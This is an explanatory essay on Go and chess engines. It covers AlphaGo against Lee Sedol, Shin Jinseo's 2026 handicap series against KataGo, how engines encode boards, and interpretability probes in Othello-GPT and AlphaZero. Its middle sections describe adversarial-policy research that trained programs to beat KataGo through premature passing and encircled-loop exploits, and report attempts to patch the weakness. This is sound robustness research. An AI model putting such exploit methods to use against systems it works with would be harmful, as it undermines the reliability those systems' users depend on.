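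In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an enemy stone to press it down towards the edge. Players learn from an early age to make this move on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes memories of the moment from two DeepMind researchers. David Silver, who was in Seoul, recalled that some players wondered whether the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot was watching in London with colleagues while one of them, Lucas Baker, explained the game. Baker stopped in surprise, then tried to work out why AlphaGo had chosen a move he wouldn't have expected from a person. The group spent the next hour or two discussing what AlphaGo's plan could be.

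Fan Hui, who was at the match, said that AlphaGo's move wasn't a human move and called it beautiful. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply, and later lost the game. He said afterwards that he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but this move convinced him that it was creative.

The journalist Cade Metz reported in *Wired* that AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing move 37 at one in 10,000. This number measures only how unusual the move was, although people often quote it as a measure of how brilliant it was. It came from AlphaGo's policy network, which had first learned to predict human moves, much as Maia did later. The network learned from games by strong amateurs on an online server, so the estimate doesn't really apply to professionals. Nobody can check the estimate either, because the position has occurred only once.

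Lee also lost the third game, which decided the match. In the fourth he was behind when he played move 78, a wedge between two of AlphaGo's stones in the centre. AlphaGo then misjudged the position, played several poor moves and resigned. Metz reported that AlphaGo had given move 78 the same one-in-10,000 chance. The Chinese champion Gu Li called it a divine move, while Lee said it was the only move he could see.

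Lee then said that AlphaGo seemed to have more trouble when it played Black and seemed to malfunction when a move surprised it. He had little evidence for the first weakness, as AlphaGo had played Black only twice and won once, and he based the second on a single move. Lee asked to play Black in the last game because he had already won with White, so his idea about colours went untested. He lost that game, and AlphaGo won the match 4–1.

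### Shin Jinseo and KataGo

Ten years later, Shin Jinseo knew far more about his opponent. Professionals use KataGo every day, and Shin is nicknamed "Shin-telligence" because his style is so close to an AI's. But according to Yangcheng Evening News' *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), his moves match the AI's recommendations only 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5%. If he had predicted the AI's moves by asking what he would play himself, he would have been wrong more often than right.

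The two played three games in Seoul on 17, 19 and 21 July 2026, and Shin won the series 2–1. Some headlines, such as PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, leave out that he had a handicap. The conditions were these:

- Shin placed two black stones before KataGo's first move, which gave him a lead of about 18 points. KataGo's estimate of his chance of winning started at 99%.
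- Shin had five hours per game, and after that 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate while he was thinking.
- KataGo ran on four graphics cards, which Korea JoongAng Daily reports were enough to examine 26,000 variations in 20 seconds.

Shin chose the two-stone handicap himself. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin thought people couldn't win an even game, and that three stones would make him the favourite. Two stones gave him a real lead, but not a safe one. The American Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz, in *go lives*, that another engine, FineArt, wins about 90% of its casual online games against professionals with the same handicap. According to The Korea Times, many experts before the series would have counted a single win for Shin as a success.

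He prepared for months. At a press conference before the first game, he gave what amounts to a forecast from his model of KataGo. He put his chances of winning below 10% if a game turned into a fight, and at 60% to 70% if he could take it into the endgame, when the main territories are settled and the players contest the last few points along the borders. He therefore planned to avoid fighting and keep as much of his 18-point lead as he could.

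His accounts of his practice games conflict. At that press conference, he told reporters, including Korea JoongAng Daily, that he couldn't win any games with two stones at first but began to win more as he prepared. After the series, he said in Seoul Shinmun's *AI·인간의 미래, ‘공존’에 달렸다… 맞설 수 없다면 ‘동행’이 답이다* (2026) that he had never won with two stones in practice, even against a weaker KataGo with less time. If the later account is right, his forecast for endgames was largely a guess.

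#### The first game

With its second stone of the game, KataGo approached Shin's corner stone from three spaces away instead of playing one of the usual moves near it. Shin thought the move itself had lost KataGo about a point, but he had never seen it before, and it made a month of preparation useless. He told reporters he had even felt like asking to restart the game.

According to Morse, Shin took the strange move as a sign that KataGo would try to trick him instead of playing its best moves. A strong human player giving a handicap might well do that, because the simplest way to catch up is to confuse the weaker player. KataGo does have a special mode for handicap games, which it learned by playing against copies of itself that searched less. The mode favours aggressive moves that a weaker player is likely to answer badly. Morse also thought at first that the mode was on, but the organisers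 had switched it off. He could not explain the move. KataGo's search is slightly random, but he thought it astoundingly unlikely that this was the cause.

Shin played too cautiously for a while, then felt he had to make up for it and played too aggressively. A small error at move 90 forced him to attack White's stones in the centre. The attack failed, KataGo took the lead for the first time around move 103, and Shin resigned after 245 moves.

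His beliefs about KataGo had made the loss more likely. He told Seoul Shinmun that he thought nobody could recover after losing ground to an AI, and that this shook him even though he had started with a 99% chance of winning. The reputation of AIs also affects other professionals. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) says that players feel almost certain an AI has an answer ready when it starts a fight or leaves a weak group of stones undefended. Kasparov had made the same assumption when he resigned a game he could probably have drawn.

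#### The second game

Shin needed to reduce the area still in play, so he used a joseki, a standard sequence of moves in a corner. This one has more than fifty moves and many traps, and professionals still make mistakes in it against each other, but Shin had memorised it. After 53 moves, which took about five minutes, a quarter of the board was settled and he still had nearly all of his lead.

Reports differ on who started the sequence. Korea JoongAng Daily says KataGo opened with it. IBTimes Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* says Shin steered the game into it after KataGo invaded his corner, and chose a complicated version over a simpler one. Both may be true, since the sequence includes moves by both players.

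Morse pointed out that nobody tells KataGo that its opponent is a person. Without a model of Shin, KataGo could not allow for the fact that he had memorised the sequence using its own answers, and he could use his model of KataGo against it.

He broke his own rule in the middle of the game. Fighting had begun in the centre, and he could either connect his stones and wait or cut a large group of white stones in two. He cut at move 102. He said afterwards that he had held back from attacking many times, and that he cut this time only because he had checked the clock and seen that he had time to calculate. His estimated chance of winning fell to 89% at one point in the fight, but he won by 4.5 points.

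Shin also admitted that he could only guess at the size of his lead. He was 7 or 8 points ahead as the game neared its later stages, but he played a forceful move in case his lead was too small. He would have chosen something safer if he had known how far ahead he was. Morse thinks people are furthest behind machines in judging positions. In his opinion, Shin calculated sequences better than KataGo in all three games but was much worse at judging which of the resulting positions was best.

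#### The third game

KataGo opened the last game differently. In practice, one reply to this opening had always led Shin to similar games in which his chances were very good. He thought for 2 minutes and 25 seconds, then played something else. He explained in Kyunghyang Shinmun's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다···인간의 ‘자유의지’ AI의 완벽함 깨* that he wanted to take a new path, even though KataGo would know it and he would not.

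After that Shin kept to his plan. There were no big fights, and in the upper right he accepted a small loss to keep the position simple and reduce the chance of something going wrong. The commentator Park Jung-sang said in Segye Ilbo's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* that Shin knew it was a loss when he chose it. He won by 11.5 points after 221 moves, so he gave up about 7 of the 18.5 points he had started with, an average of 0.06 points for each of his roughly 110 moves. In the second game he had given up 14. The Korea Times reports that his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%, and Korean papers put it at 99% throughout.

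Shin said afterwards that "AI's weakness seems to be that it is too perfect". Even when it is behind, he said, it doesn't take desperate risks. A losing human player will often try a move that should fail, hoping that the opponent won't find the answer. Shin told Seoul Shinmun that he had planned to exploit the way KataGo plays only "blue spots", the moves that analysis programs mark in blue as the best available. He found it hard to claim that this had worked in the second game, but thought it had in the third.

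### Which parts of Shin's model held up?

The third game was consistent with Shin's forecast about endgames, though one win can't distinguish a 60% chance from a 90% one. His forecast about fights fit the results less well, since he lost the fight in the first game but won the one in the second. With a 10% chance each time, he would still have won at least one of two such games 19% of the time ($1 - 0.9^2$), so the result is only weak evidence that he had been too pessimistic. He also started the second fight with a quarter of the board already settled, plenty of time and a comfortable lead, so a better rule might be that fighting KataGo is hopeless on an open board but possible on a small one.

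The rule that KataGo plays only the best moves failed almost immediately, when KataGo played an odd approach in the first game. The rule was still useful later because it let Shin expect steady pressure and prepare for it.

KataGo did lose the third game without gambling, as Shin said an AI would, but this may have more to do with the organisers' settings than with AI in general. With the handicap mode off, KataGo chose its moves as if its opponent were as strong as itself, and against such an opponent a desperate trick only makes things worse. With the mode on, it plays more of the risky moves that Shin said it doesn't play. Morse has heard that the sponsors may switch it on for a rematch next year, which would test whether what Shin learned about KataGo still applies with that setting changed.

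Researchers had discovered that Go engines, including KataGo, could badly misread certain surrounded groups of stones. Morse said that Shin did not exploit this weakness, and that KataGo's developers have since trained it on the most obvious cases.

Shin was cautious about how much he had shown. He told The Korea Times that he still wasn't confident he could beat KataGo consistently with two stones. He also told Kim (2026), in *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신*, that winning an even game remains out of reach. His method depended on having a lead to protect. In an even game, he said, he would have to go back to fighting, where he rates his chances lowest.

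## What does the machine perceive on the board?

Before a neural network can process a chess position, software has to turn it into numbers. The choice of numbers determines what information the network receives and what it has to compute itself.

### What the engine is given

AlphaZero receives a chess position as a stack of 119 grids, each 8 by 8, with one cell for each square. One grid has a 1 wherever the player to move has a pawn and a 0 everywhere else. Another does the same for that player's knights, and so on for all six kinds of piece on each side, which takes 12 grids. Two more record whether the position has occurred before. AlphaZero gets these 14 grids for the current position and for each of the seven before it, 112 in all. The other seven grids give the colour of the player to move, the move number, the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, and each side's rights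 to castle (a joint move of king and rook that a player can't make once either piece has moved).

Some of this information isn't visible on a real board. A spectator who arrives mid-game, for example, can't tell from the pieces alone whether White may still castle. Leela's standard input is similar, with 112 grids. For Go, AlphaZero uses only 17 grids. Each of the last eight positions has two, one for each side's stones, and the remaining grid shows the colour to move. In every case the grids separate the pieces of the side to move from the opponent's, and in chess the board is turned round for Black.

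KataGo gets more help, including grids based on liberties, the empty points directly next to a stone. Connected stones of one colour form a chain and share their liberties, and the opponent captures the whole chain by filling the last one. Wu's original design gave KataGo 18 grids. Besides the stones and the last five moves, they marked every chain with one, two or three liberties and every move that would illegally repeat an earlier position.

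They also marked the stones that a player could capture in a ladder, where one player chases a chain across the board in a zigzag, leaving it a single liberty each time, until the chain hits the edge or reaches a friendly stone. Beginners learn to follow a ladder by eye, but Go networks are bad at it, so ordinary code works out the ladders and gives KataGo's network the answer.

### What a master takes in

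William Chase and Herbert Simon studied human perception of the board in *Perception in Chess* (1973). They showed a master, a good club player and a beginner a position from a real game for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild it from memory. On the first attempt, the master correctly placed about 16 of roughly 25 pieces, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master did no better than the others, and all three placed only a few correctly.

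Chase and Simon also filmed the players copying a position from one board to another. The players glanced at the original, put down several pieces in quick succession, and glanced again. Pieces placed after the same glance usually defended one another, stood side by side, or were of the same colour or kind. Chase and Simon called these groups chunks. A castled king, its rook and the three pawns in front of them might form one chunk, so a master can remember five pieces as a single item.

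Fernand Gobet and Simon found in 1996 that chunks could not explain everything. They trained a chess master until he could reproduce nine positions seen one after another, with as many as 160 pieces in the right place. This is far more than a person could hold in short-term memory as separate chunks. They proposed that masters also have templates, which are outlines of familiar types of position with gaps that the player can quickly fill in. (Gobet and Simon also found that stronger players do keep a small advantage on random positions.)

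In 1976, Judith Reitman gave the memory test to a Go master and a beginner. The master's large advantage on real positions almost disappeared on random ones. When she asked him to circle the stones that belonged together, his circles overlapped, so one stone could be part of several groups.

A chess master sees a position already divided into meaningful groups of pieces, and may misremember the exact square of a pawn that doesn't matter. AlphaZero's input gives the exact square of every piece but doesn't group them, so any grouping has to arise inside the network.

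### How information crosses the board

AlphaZero's network and KataGo's older networks are convolutional. Each layer calculates new numbers for every point on the board from the numbers at that point and its eight neighbours. Information can therefore travel only one step per layer, so it needs at least 18 layers to cross a Go board. KataGo has enough layers for this. It also calculates averages over the whole board and passes them directly to every point, but an average doesn't show which stones are connected.

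In a discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu compared this process to a game of telephone. Suppose the network has to count the liberties of a long chain. Each stone can add its own liberties to the number from the neighbour on one side and pass the total to the neighbour on the other. This gives the right count for a straight chain, and for a branching one if the branches never rejoin.

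If the chain forms a loop, the messages can keep going round. In a ring of stones with five liberties, the count is five after one lap, but nothing marks where the count started, so after a second lap it is ten. The network could avoid this by tracking which stones it had already counted, but that method is more complicated and harder to learn. Wu pointed out that programmers make the same mistake when they forget to mark the places their code has visited.

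In a transformer such as Leela's, a process called attention lets the units for the 64 squares, which Sandmann and colleagues call tokens, all exchange information within a single layer. Information takes one step to travel between a bishop on a1 and a king on h8, compared with seven in a convolutional network.

Maia-3, the engine that imitates people, works on the same principle. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, explains that its attention depends partly on what stands on the squares and partly on their geometry, since chess pieces often act at a distance. Maia-3 also receives the rating of the player it should imitate, which Litman raised from 700 to 2500 without changing the network or the positions. The calculations behind a knight fork, a knight move that attacks two pieces at once, moved 0.88 of a layer deeper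 into the eight-layer network. The network can therefore process the same board differently when only the rating changes.

Long chains remain difficult even with attention. Whether two distant stones connect depends on all the stones between them, so a transformer has to combine information about many pairs of points.

### A program trained to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training another program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary began with random parameters and learned much as AlphaZero did, with three changes:

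- It played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own moves.
- When its search reached a position with KataGo to move, it used KataGo's policy to predict the reply. In ordinary self-play, an engine's search assumes that the opponent would choose as it would.
- It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

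The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A Go game ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules KataGo was using, territory doesn't count if it contains stray enemy stones. The adversary left such stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed anyway, predicting a win by about 135 points on average. The adversary then passed too and won by about 86. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. When Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost every game.

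They repeated the training against this patched KataGo, and the new adversary found a much more serious weakness. Its training used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's. These are its results against the strongest KataGo network of the time, without the patch:

| KataGo's playouts per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy only) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
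| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 playouts. At 10 million playouts, a single move takes over an hour on a good home computer. They also gave KataGo a billion playouts in each of five positions where it had made the losing mistake, and it chose a losing move every time.

The adversary plays Go at about the level of a novice. Wang and colleagues put it on a public Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu. A novice can beat the adversary and KataGo beats the novice, yet the adversary beats KataGo, so its wins must come from a specific fault in KataGo.

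### The encircled loop

The fault concerns groups, sets of stones that live or die together. A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it, usually because it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, and the opponent can't fill both at once.

The adversary starts by placing a small group where KataGo will surround it, and KataGo's surrounding stones join into a loop. The adversary then slowly surrounds the loop from outside, while KataGo plays elsewhere and builds a huge lead. In a game that Wang and colleagues analysed move by move, KataGo could have saved the loop with a simple move as late as move 188. They thought even someone who had played for only a few months might have found it. Instead, it played elsewhere and lost the loop and the game.

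During most of these games, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning stayed above 99%, and often it collapsed only one move before the capture. By then the loop had a single liberty left, a condition that KataGo's input marks directly. The network may not have detected the danger until that mark appeared.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, learned the method by studying the adversary's games. Without help from a computer, he then used it to win 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was the strongest program on the server. He also won after giving it three, five and nine handicap stones, although a professional with nine extra stones would beat practically anyone. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) describes the strategy as simple enough to teach to a person.

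Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, a separate Go engine built on AlphaZero's method, at 100,000 playouts per move. The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against Facebook's ELF OpenGo, without having trained on either. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat such engines. Other people have since used loops to beat several more engines.

### What the failure implies about living groups

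KataGo's error seems to depend on the surrounding stones forming a loop, not just on there being enemy stones inside the group. Wu edited positions so that the surrounding stones no longer linked back to themselves, while the inner group stayed trapped, and KataGo then judged them correctly. Wang and colleagues also broke loops by changing the colour of a single stone. This hardly affected the score and left the best moves the same, but it changed KataGo's evaluation dramatically. Inside the network, the two versions of a position differed most clearly in a few sets of activations at layer 26, with no comparable difference at layer 25.

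So the loop itself causes the error. This is good evidence that KataGo doesn't represent a group's safety as the rules define it. The rules count each empty point next to the chain once, whatever the chain's shape. KataGo appears to use a substitute that is right for nearly all groups but wrong for large loops.

The substitute may be the repeated counting that Wu described, but this is less certain. One participant in the discussion doubted that liberty counting could be the full explanation, because KataGo solves other problems that involve liberties inside a group. Wu replied that those problems support his view because they contain no large loop. He said he was more than 70% confident that he was broadly right but had no direct confirmation.

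His account also depends on how rare such positions are. He estimated that large loops of stones that aren't already safe occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so KataGo lost very little in training by misjudging them. Small loops, such as the ring of stones around an eye, are common and fit within a few layers of the network, and KataGo handles them well.

Human perception also depends on familiar patterns, as the experiments with random positions show. But a person who doesn't recognise a shape can still count its liberties one by one. KataGo can search instead, and playing the moves out would reveal the capture. This helps, but the search relies on the same faulty evaluation to decide which moves to explore.

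### Attempts to repair the fault

In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with loops, and he had added many of these positions by hand. Within months the adversary could hardly win. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired KataGo, and the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 playouts, using a slightly different loop.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence again after KataGo had trained on loops for longer. A new adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 playouts. Another, which did not use a loop, won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 playouts. It induced KataGo to give away two stones needlessly in a position where the rule against repetition would stop KataGo from retaking. KataGo had trained under that rule, and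 its input marks the moves that the rule forbids.

Tseng and colleagues next had KataGo and an adversary take turns training against each other for nine rounds. KataGo became good at beating the adversaries it had already met, but the final adversary still won 42% of games when KataGo used 65,536 playouts. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of KataGo's computation, won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 playouts but only 4% when it used 4,096, so search gave some protection against this one. All these adversaries used loops, which differed in size, position or contents. A person would find the loops about equally easy to deal with, but KataGo had to learn them almost case by case.

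Tseng and colleagues also replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, which should have done much better if the game of telephone were the whole explanation. Their transformer reached the level of top professionals, yet an adversary adapted to it won 78% of games at 65,536 playouts. Even the original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% at 512 playouts. Convolution therefore can't be the only cause. They suspect self-play, because an engine that plays only itself may never reach the positions that would expose its mistake. This agrees with the part of Wu's account about rare positions.

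In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues alternated convolutional and transformer layers in one network. They started 720 games against the original adversary from positions where a loop had already formed. The adversary beat a purely convolutional network in 70% of these games and the mixed network in 24%. The mixed network was also better at ladders. In 80% of cases, a probe could read from its activations whether the chased stones would escape, compared with 59% for the convolutional network. But Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against their design, and new adversaries defeated the earlier defences.

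KataGo's developers released the first official version with transformer support on 29 July 2026, eight days after Shin's series ended, and moved its self-play to transformers from late August. They describe the new networks as stronger and more efficient. Greater strength alone is not evidence that the fault has gone, because the faulty networks were already far stronger than any person. Wu told Scientific American that the best Go engines were "superhuman on average" but not in the worst cases.

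### Boards that nobody supplied

KataGo receives the position of every stone but can still misjudge a loop of stones. Some language models, by contrast, construct an internal representation of the board even though their input doesn't include one.

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, solely to predict the next move in games of Othello (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). Players place discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that lie in a line between the new disc and another of the same colour. The training data was 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares, with no description of the board, the rules or the disc colours.

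Othello-GPT learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of 0.01%. It could not simply have memorised the games. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible first moves, and it predicted illegal moves in those games only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to read the state of each square from the model's activations. The best probes were wrong on about 1.7% of squares. On a model with random parameters, the same kind of probe was wrong on about a quarter of squares, so most of the information came from training.

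A successful probe shows that information is present, but the model might not use it. Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board in 1,000 test cases. For boards that could arise in a real game, the average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. The edit worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce, which confirmed that the model was using the board state encoded in its activations to choose moves.

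The simplest probes, which only add up weighted activations, had misclassified about a fifth of squares. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg showed in 2023 that these probes did badly because Li's team had trained them to classify discs in human terms, as black or white. When Nanda's team trained simple probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, they were right more than 99% of the time. Othello-GPT had learned through training the same division that AlphaZero's designers chose for its grids.

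Adam Karvonen extended the work to chess in 2024 with Chess-GPT, which he trained on 16 million human games written as text. Simple probes recovered the contents of about 99% of squares. When he deleted a piece from the real position, only about 40% of the model's moves were legal, but about 90% were legal when he also deleted the piece from the model's inner board. Litman likewise cites this as evidence that the model uses the inner board in its calculations.

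Training on moves rewards such a model for keeping track of every piece on the board. A chess record might show only that a knight goes to f3, and nobody can tell whether that move is legal without knowing where the knights are. KataGo's training, by contrast, gave it almost no reward for keeping track of large loops.

A player can't infer what an engine perceives from the stones on the board, or even from a list of the engine's inputs. When Pelrine played KataGo, both had the same loop of stones on the board, but only Pelrine's moves took account of the danger to the loop.

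## What does the machine believe about a position?

While its opponent was surrounding the loop, KataGo kept estimating its own chance of winning at above 99%. If an engine has anything like a belief, it is this estimate. It concerns who is winning, which is what players most want to know, and it can be wrong.

### From evaluations to chances

In Go, where draws hardly ever happen, the value $v$ converts directly into a win rate. In chess, it stands for the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, and the same conversion gives the expected score, with a draw counting as half a point:

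$$v = P(\text{win}) - P(\text{loss}), \qquad \text{expected score} = \frac{v+1}{2}$$

A value of 0.30 gives an expected score of 0.65. White might win 65% of games from one position with this value and lose the other 35%, but win 30% from another and draw the other 70%. A player who needs only a draw to win a tournament would much prefer the second position. Leela and Stockfish can therefore also display separate chances for a win, a draw and a loss.

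Stockfish normally displays its evaluation in pawns, and programmers count in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The chess site Lichess converts an advantage of $c$ centipawns into a win chance with this formula:

$$\text{win chance} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.00368\,c}}$$

An advantage of one pawn ($c = 100$) gives $1/(1 + e^{-0.368})$, or about 59%. Press and Golubev use the same formula to convert advantages of 75 to 125 centipawns into chances of 57% to 61%. The formula gives 50% for a level position, but many level games end in draws, so the result is closer to an expected score. By the same formula, AlphaZero's value of 0.30 corresponds to an advantage of about 168 centipawns.

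The right conversion from evaluation to expected score depends on who is playing, because engines waste fewer advantages than people do. Since 2022, Stockfish's developers have scaled its evaluation so that +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning against itself. Most of the remaining games are draws, so the expected score is close to 75%, far above the 59% from the Lichess formula, which is based on human games.

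University at Buffalo's *Value and Points Expectation* (2025) fits a curve to human results, using more than 100,000 positions from games between players rated within ten points of 2000. It sorts the positions by engine evaluation, divides them into blocks of 100, and plots the share of points the players went on to score in each block. The resulting S-shaped curve shows what share of the points a strong club player can expect to score from a position with a given evaluation, which the engine itself does not estimate.

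### KataGo's points and its map of the board

KataGo also estimates the final score and the owner of each point on the board. Its ownership values run from −1, for a point the opponent is certain to own at the end of the game, to +1, for a point the player to move is certain to own. A value of 0.8 therefore means a 90% chance that the player to move will own the point.

Wu added these estimates to speed up learning. A network that learns only from wins and losses gets one result from a game of perhaps 250 moves, with no indication of which part of the board it misjudged. Adding ownership as a second target lets training correct the forecast in the region where it was wrong. When Wu removed the ownership and score targets from a short training run, KataGo needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength.

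The map forecasts who will control each point, not who controls it now. In *Predicted ownership heatmaps*, a thread on a Go forum, Wu, writing as lightvector, posted maps of corners that held a single black stone. When the stone was on the 3-4 point (three lines from one edge and four from the other), the map marked one empty point nearby as probably White's. The network predicted that White would later approach the corner by playing there and would keep the stone. When the black stone was on the 3-3 point, the white spot was somewhere else because the network predicted a different approach.

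A forum user asked whether adding up the map would give the score. lightvector answered that it would give only a rough one, because the network had learned to predict each point separately and small errors at 361 points may not cancel out. KataGo therefore estimates the score directly, along with a standard deviation that shows how uncertain the estimate is.

Players disagreed about what this score meant. In *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, a strong amateur who posts as emerus objected to remarks such as "White is ahead by 3 points on move 6", because the estimate was the average final margin when KataGo played itself and weaker players were mistaking it for points on the board. Another user analysed a professional game in which KataGo put White just over 7 points ahead after 40 moves, with a win rate of 71%. Black had territory in three corners, while White had mostly potential.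 He found the score instructive because it gave KataGo's estimate of how much solid territory that potential was worth.

A player's average margin can be positive even when she is likely to lose. *Score mean versus probability* gives the example of a player who will win by 50 points if she can kill a large group, and lose by 2 if she can't. Suppose she has a 10% chance of killing it. Her average margin is $0.1 \times 50 - 0.9 \times 2 = 3.2$ points, yet she will lose nine games out of ten.

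Wu offered to train KataGo to estimate how many points one side would have to give up to make the game even. By this measure the same player is about 2 points behind, which matches her poor chances much better. He also expected the new number to vary less between versions, because some play a little more aggressively than others, which shifts their average margins. Current versions report this figure as the lead.

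### Whose games does the estimate describe?

AlphaZero learned to evaluate positions from the results of games it played against itself, and its play is very strong but not optimal. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes it as trained to evaluate positions accurately, assuming optimal play, which is only approximately right. The difference matters when both sides make the same mistake. If both copies of an engine rate an endangered group as safe, the group may survive, and the result then appears to confirm the wrong evaluation.

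Shin Jinseo began each of his three games against KataGo in 2026 with a win rate of about 99%, but lost the first. According to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, his win rate in that game briefly rose above 99% before he made a serious mistake in the lower right.

The 99% meant that the side with two extra stones would win about 99 games in 100 if KataGo played both sides. That may have been right, but as an estimate of Shin's own chances, 99% was almost certainly too high. A player with a 99% chance of winning each game would lose at least one of three games only about 3% of the time ($1 - 0.99^3$). Shin had put his chances at 60% to 70% even if he reached the endgame he wanted.

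KataGo has no information about who its opponent is, so its estimate would have been the same for Shin, a beginner, or another copy of KataGo. A commentator who says the AI gives Shin a 99% chance has added Shin's name to the estimate.

### Human ideas inside AlphaZero

A grandmaster who thinks White is better can usually explain why, perhaps by pointing to an exposed king. AlphaZero outputs a value for a position without an explanation. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for the reasons behind that value in the network's activations.

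The researchers first wrote each human idea as a function that takes a position and returns a number. A simple one returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. For harder ideas, such as king safety, they used formulas people had written for Stockfish 8. They also added 116 functions of their own.

They then took positions from 100,000 human games and ran them through AlphaZero's network. Each of its 20 layers produces 16,384 activations, which form a list $\mathbf{z}$. Each probe is a weighted sum of these activations, plus a constant:

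$$g(\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{z} + b$$

McGrath and colleagues chose the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ to bring $g$ as close as possible to the human function on 100,000 training positions. They penalized large weights to keep the probe simple, so that it would extract information from the network instead of computing chess ideas itself. They then tested each probe on 30,000 new positions. For ideas measured on a scale, a score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe did no better than always guessing the average.

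They repeated this for every layer and for many stages of a training run of a million steps. For comparison, they also probed the raw input and an untrained network. Most ideas were hard to read until about 32,000 steps. After that, the scores rose quickly over the first layers and usually levelled off by about layer 10. These are some of the details:

| Idea | Where and when a probe could read it |
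|---|---|
| Stockfish's total evaluation | Score above 0.75 from about layer 10, after 64,000 steps |
| Whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move | More and more accurately through the whole network |
| Stockfish's measure of threats | Best in the early layers of a well-trained network, then much worse |
| Stockfish's measure of material | Less accurately in later layers after 100,000 steps |
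| Number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop | Poorly everywhere |

The checkmate result is notable because the input doesn't mark such threats. The network has to compute what the opponent could do next, so it looks at least one move ahead before the search begins.

#### From ideas to the value

McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's value from the human ideas alone. When they used only the difference in the number of each kind of piece, the weights settled near the piece values that beginners learn. This took about 128,000 training steps. When they used broader ideas, material and space (control of territory) began to help predict the value first, at 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility became important only from about 32,000 steps.

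Kramnik noticed the same order in AlphaZero's play. Before he saw the other results, he studied games between versions from different stages of training. He thought the version from 16,000 steps evaluated material only crudely, and it lost all 100 games to the version from 32,000 steps. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, he thought the main improvement was in evaluating king safety. His impressions are valuable because he formed them from the moves alone, though he was one of the researchers.

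Material explains only part of a modern evaluation. Press and Golubev collected 100,000 positions in which Stockfish rated the player to move as 125 to 250 centipawns ahead. That player had more material in only 61.5% of them.

#### Where the fit broke down

In twelve of its worst errors, the probe for Stockfish's total evaluation predicted a value more favourable to White than Stockfish's formula gave. White could capture Black's queen in all twelve positions, most of which came from the middle of an exchange of queens.

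McGrath and colleagues suggest that the probe's error reflected a real difference between the two engines' evaluations. Stockfish's formula can ignore pending captures, because the search plays them out first. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to allow for the recapture.

Most of the human ideas stop getting easier to detect, or get harder to detect, halfway through the network, so the later layers are either choosing moves or calculating things that the team had no functions for. An automatic search for patterns in those layers found many that nobody could interpret. Later researchers tried to turn such patterns into lessons for grandmasters.

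#### What a probe can't show

AlphaZero's network may not use everything that a probe can read from it. A possible example is Stockfish's measure of imbalance, which scores how well a side's mix of pieces works together. A probe could read this measure from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last one, and it contributed almost nothing to predictions of the value. The network may use imbalance in an intermediate step, or imbalance may be a by-product of other calculations.

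The probe may also have found something that only tends to accompany the human idea. Testing it on new positions doesn't rule this out, because the two will usually occur together there as well. Researchers could change the network's activations and see whether its choices change, as Li's team did with Othello-GPT, but *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* explains why such tests are harder in chess. Suppose an enemy rook attacks a queen that is shielding its own king. A researcher can't move the queen to safety without exposing the king to check. Altering the activations directly avoids this problem, but it may put the network into a state that no real position produces, and its output may then mean little.

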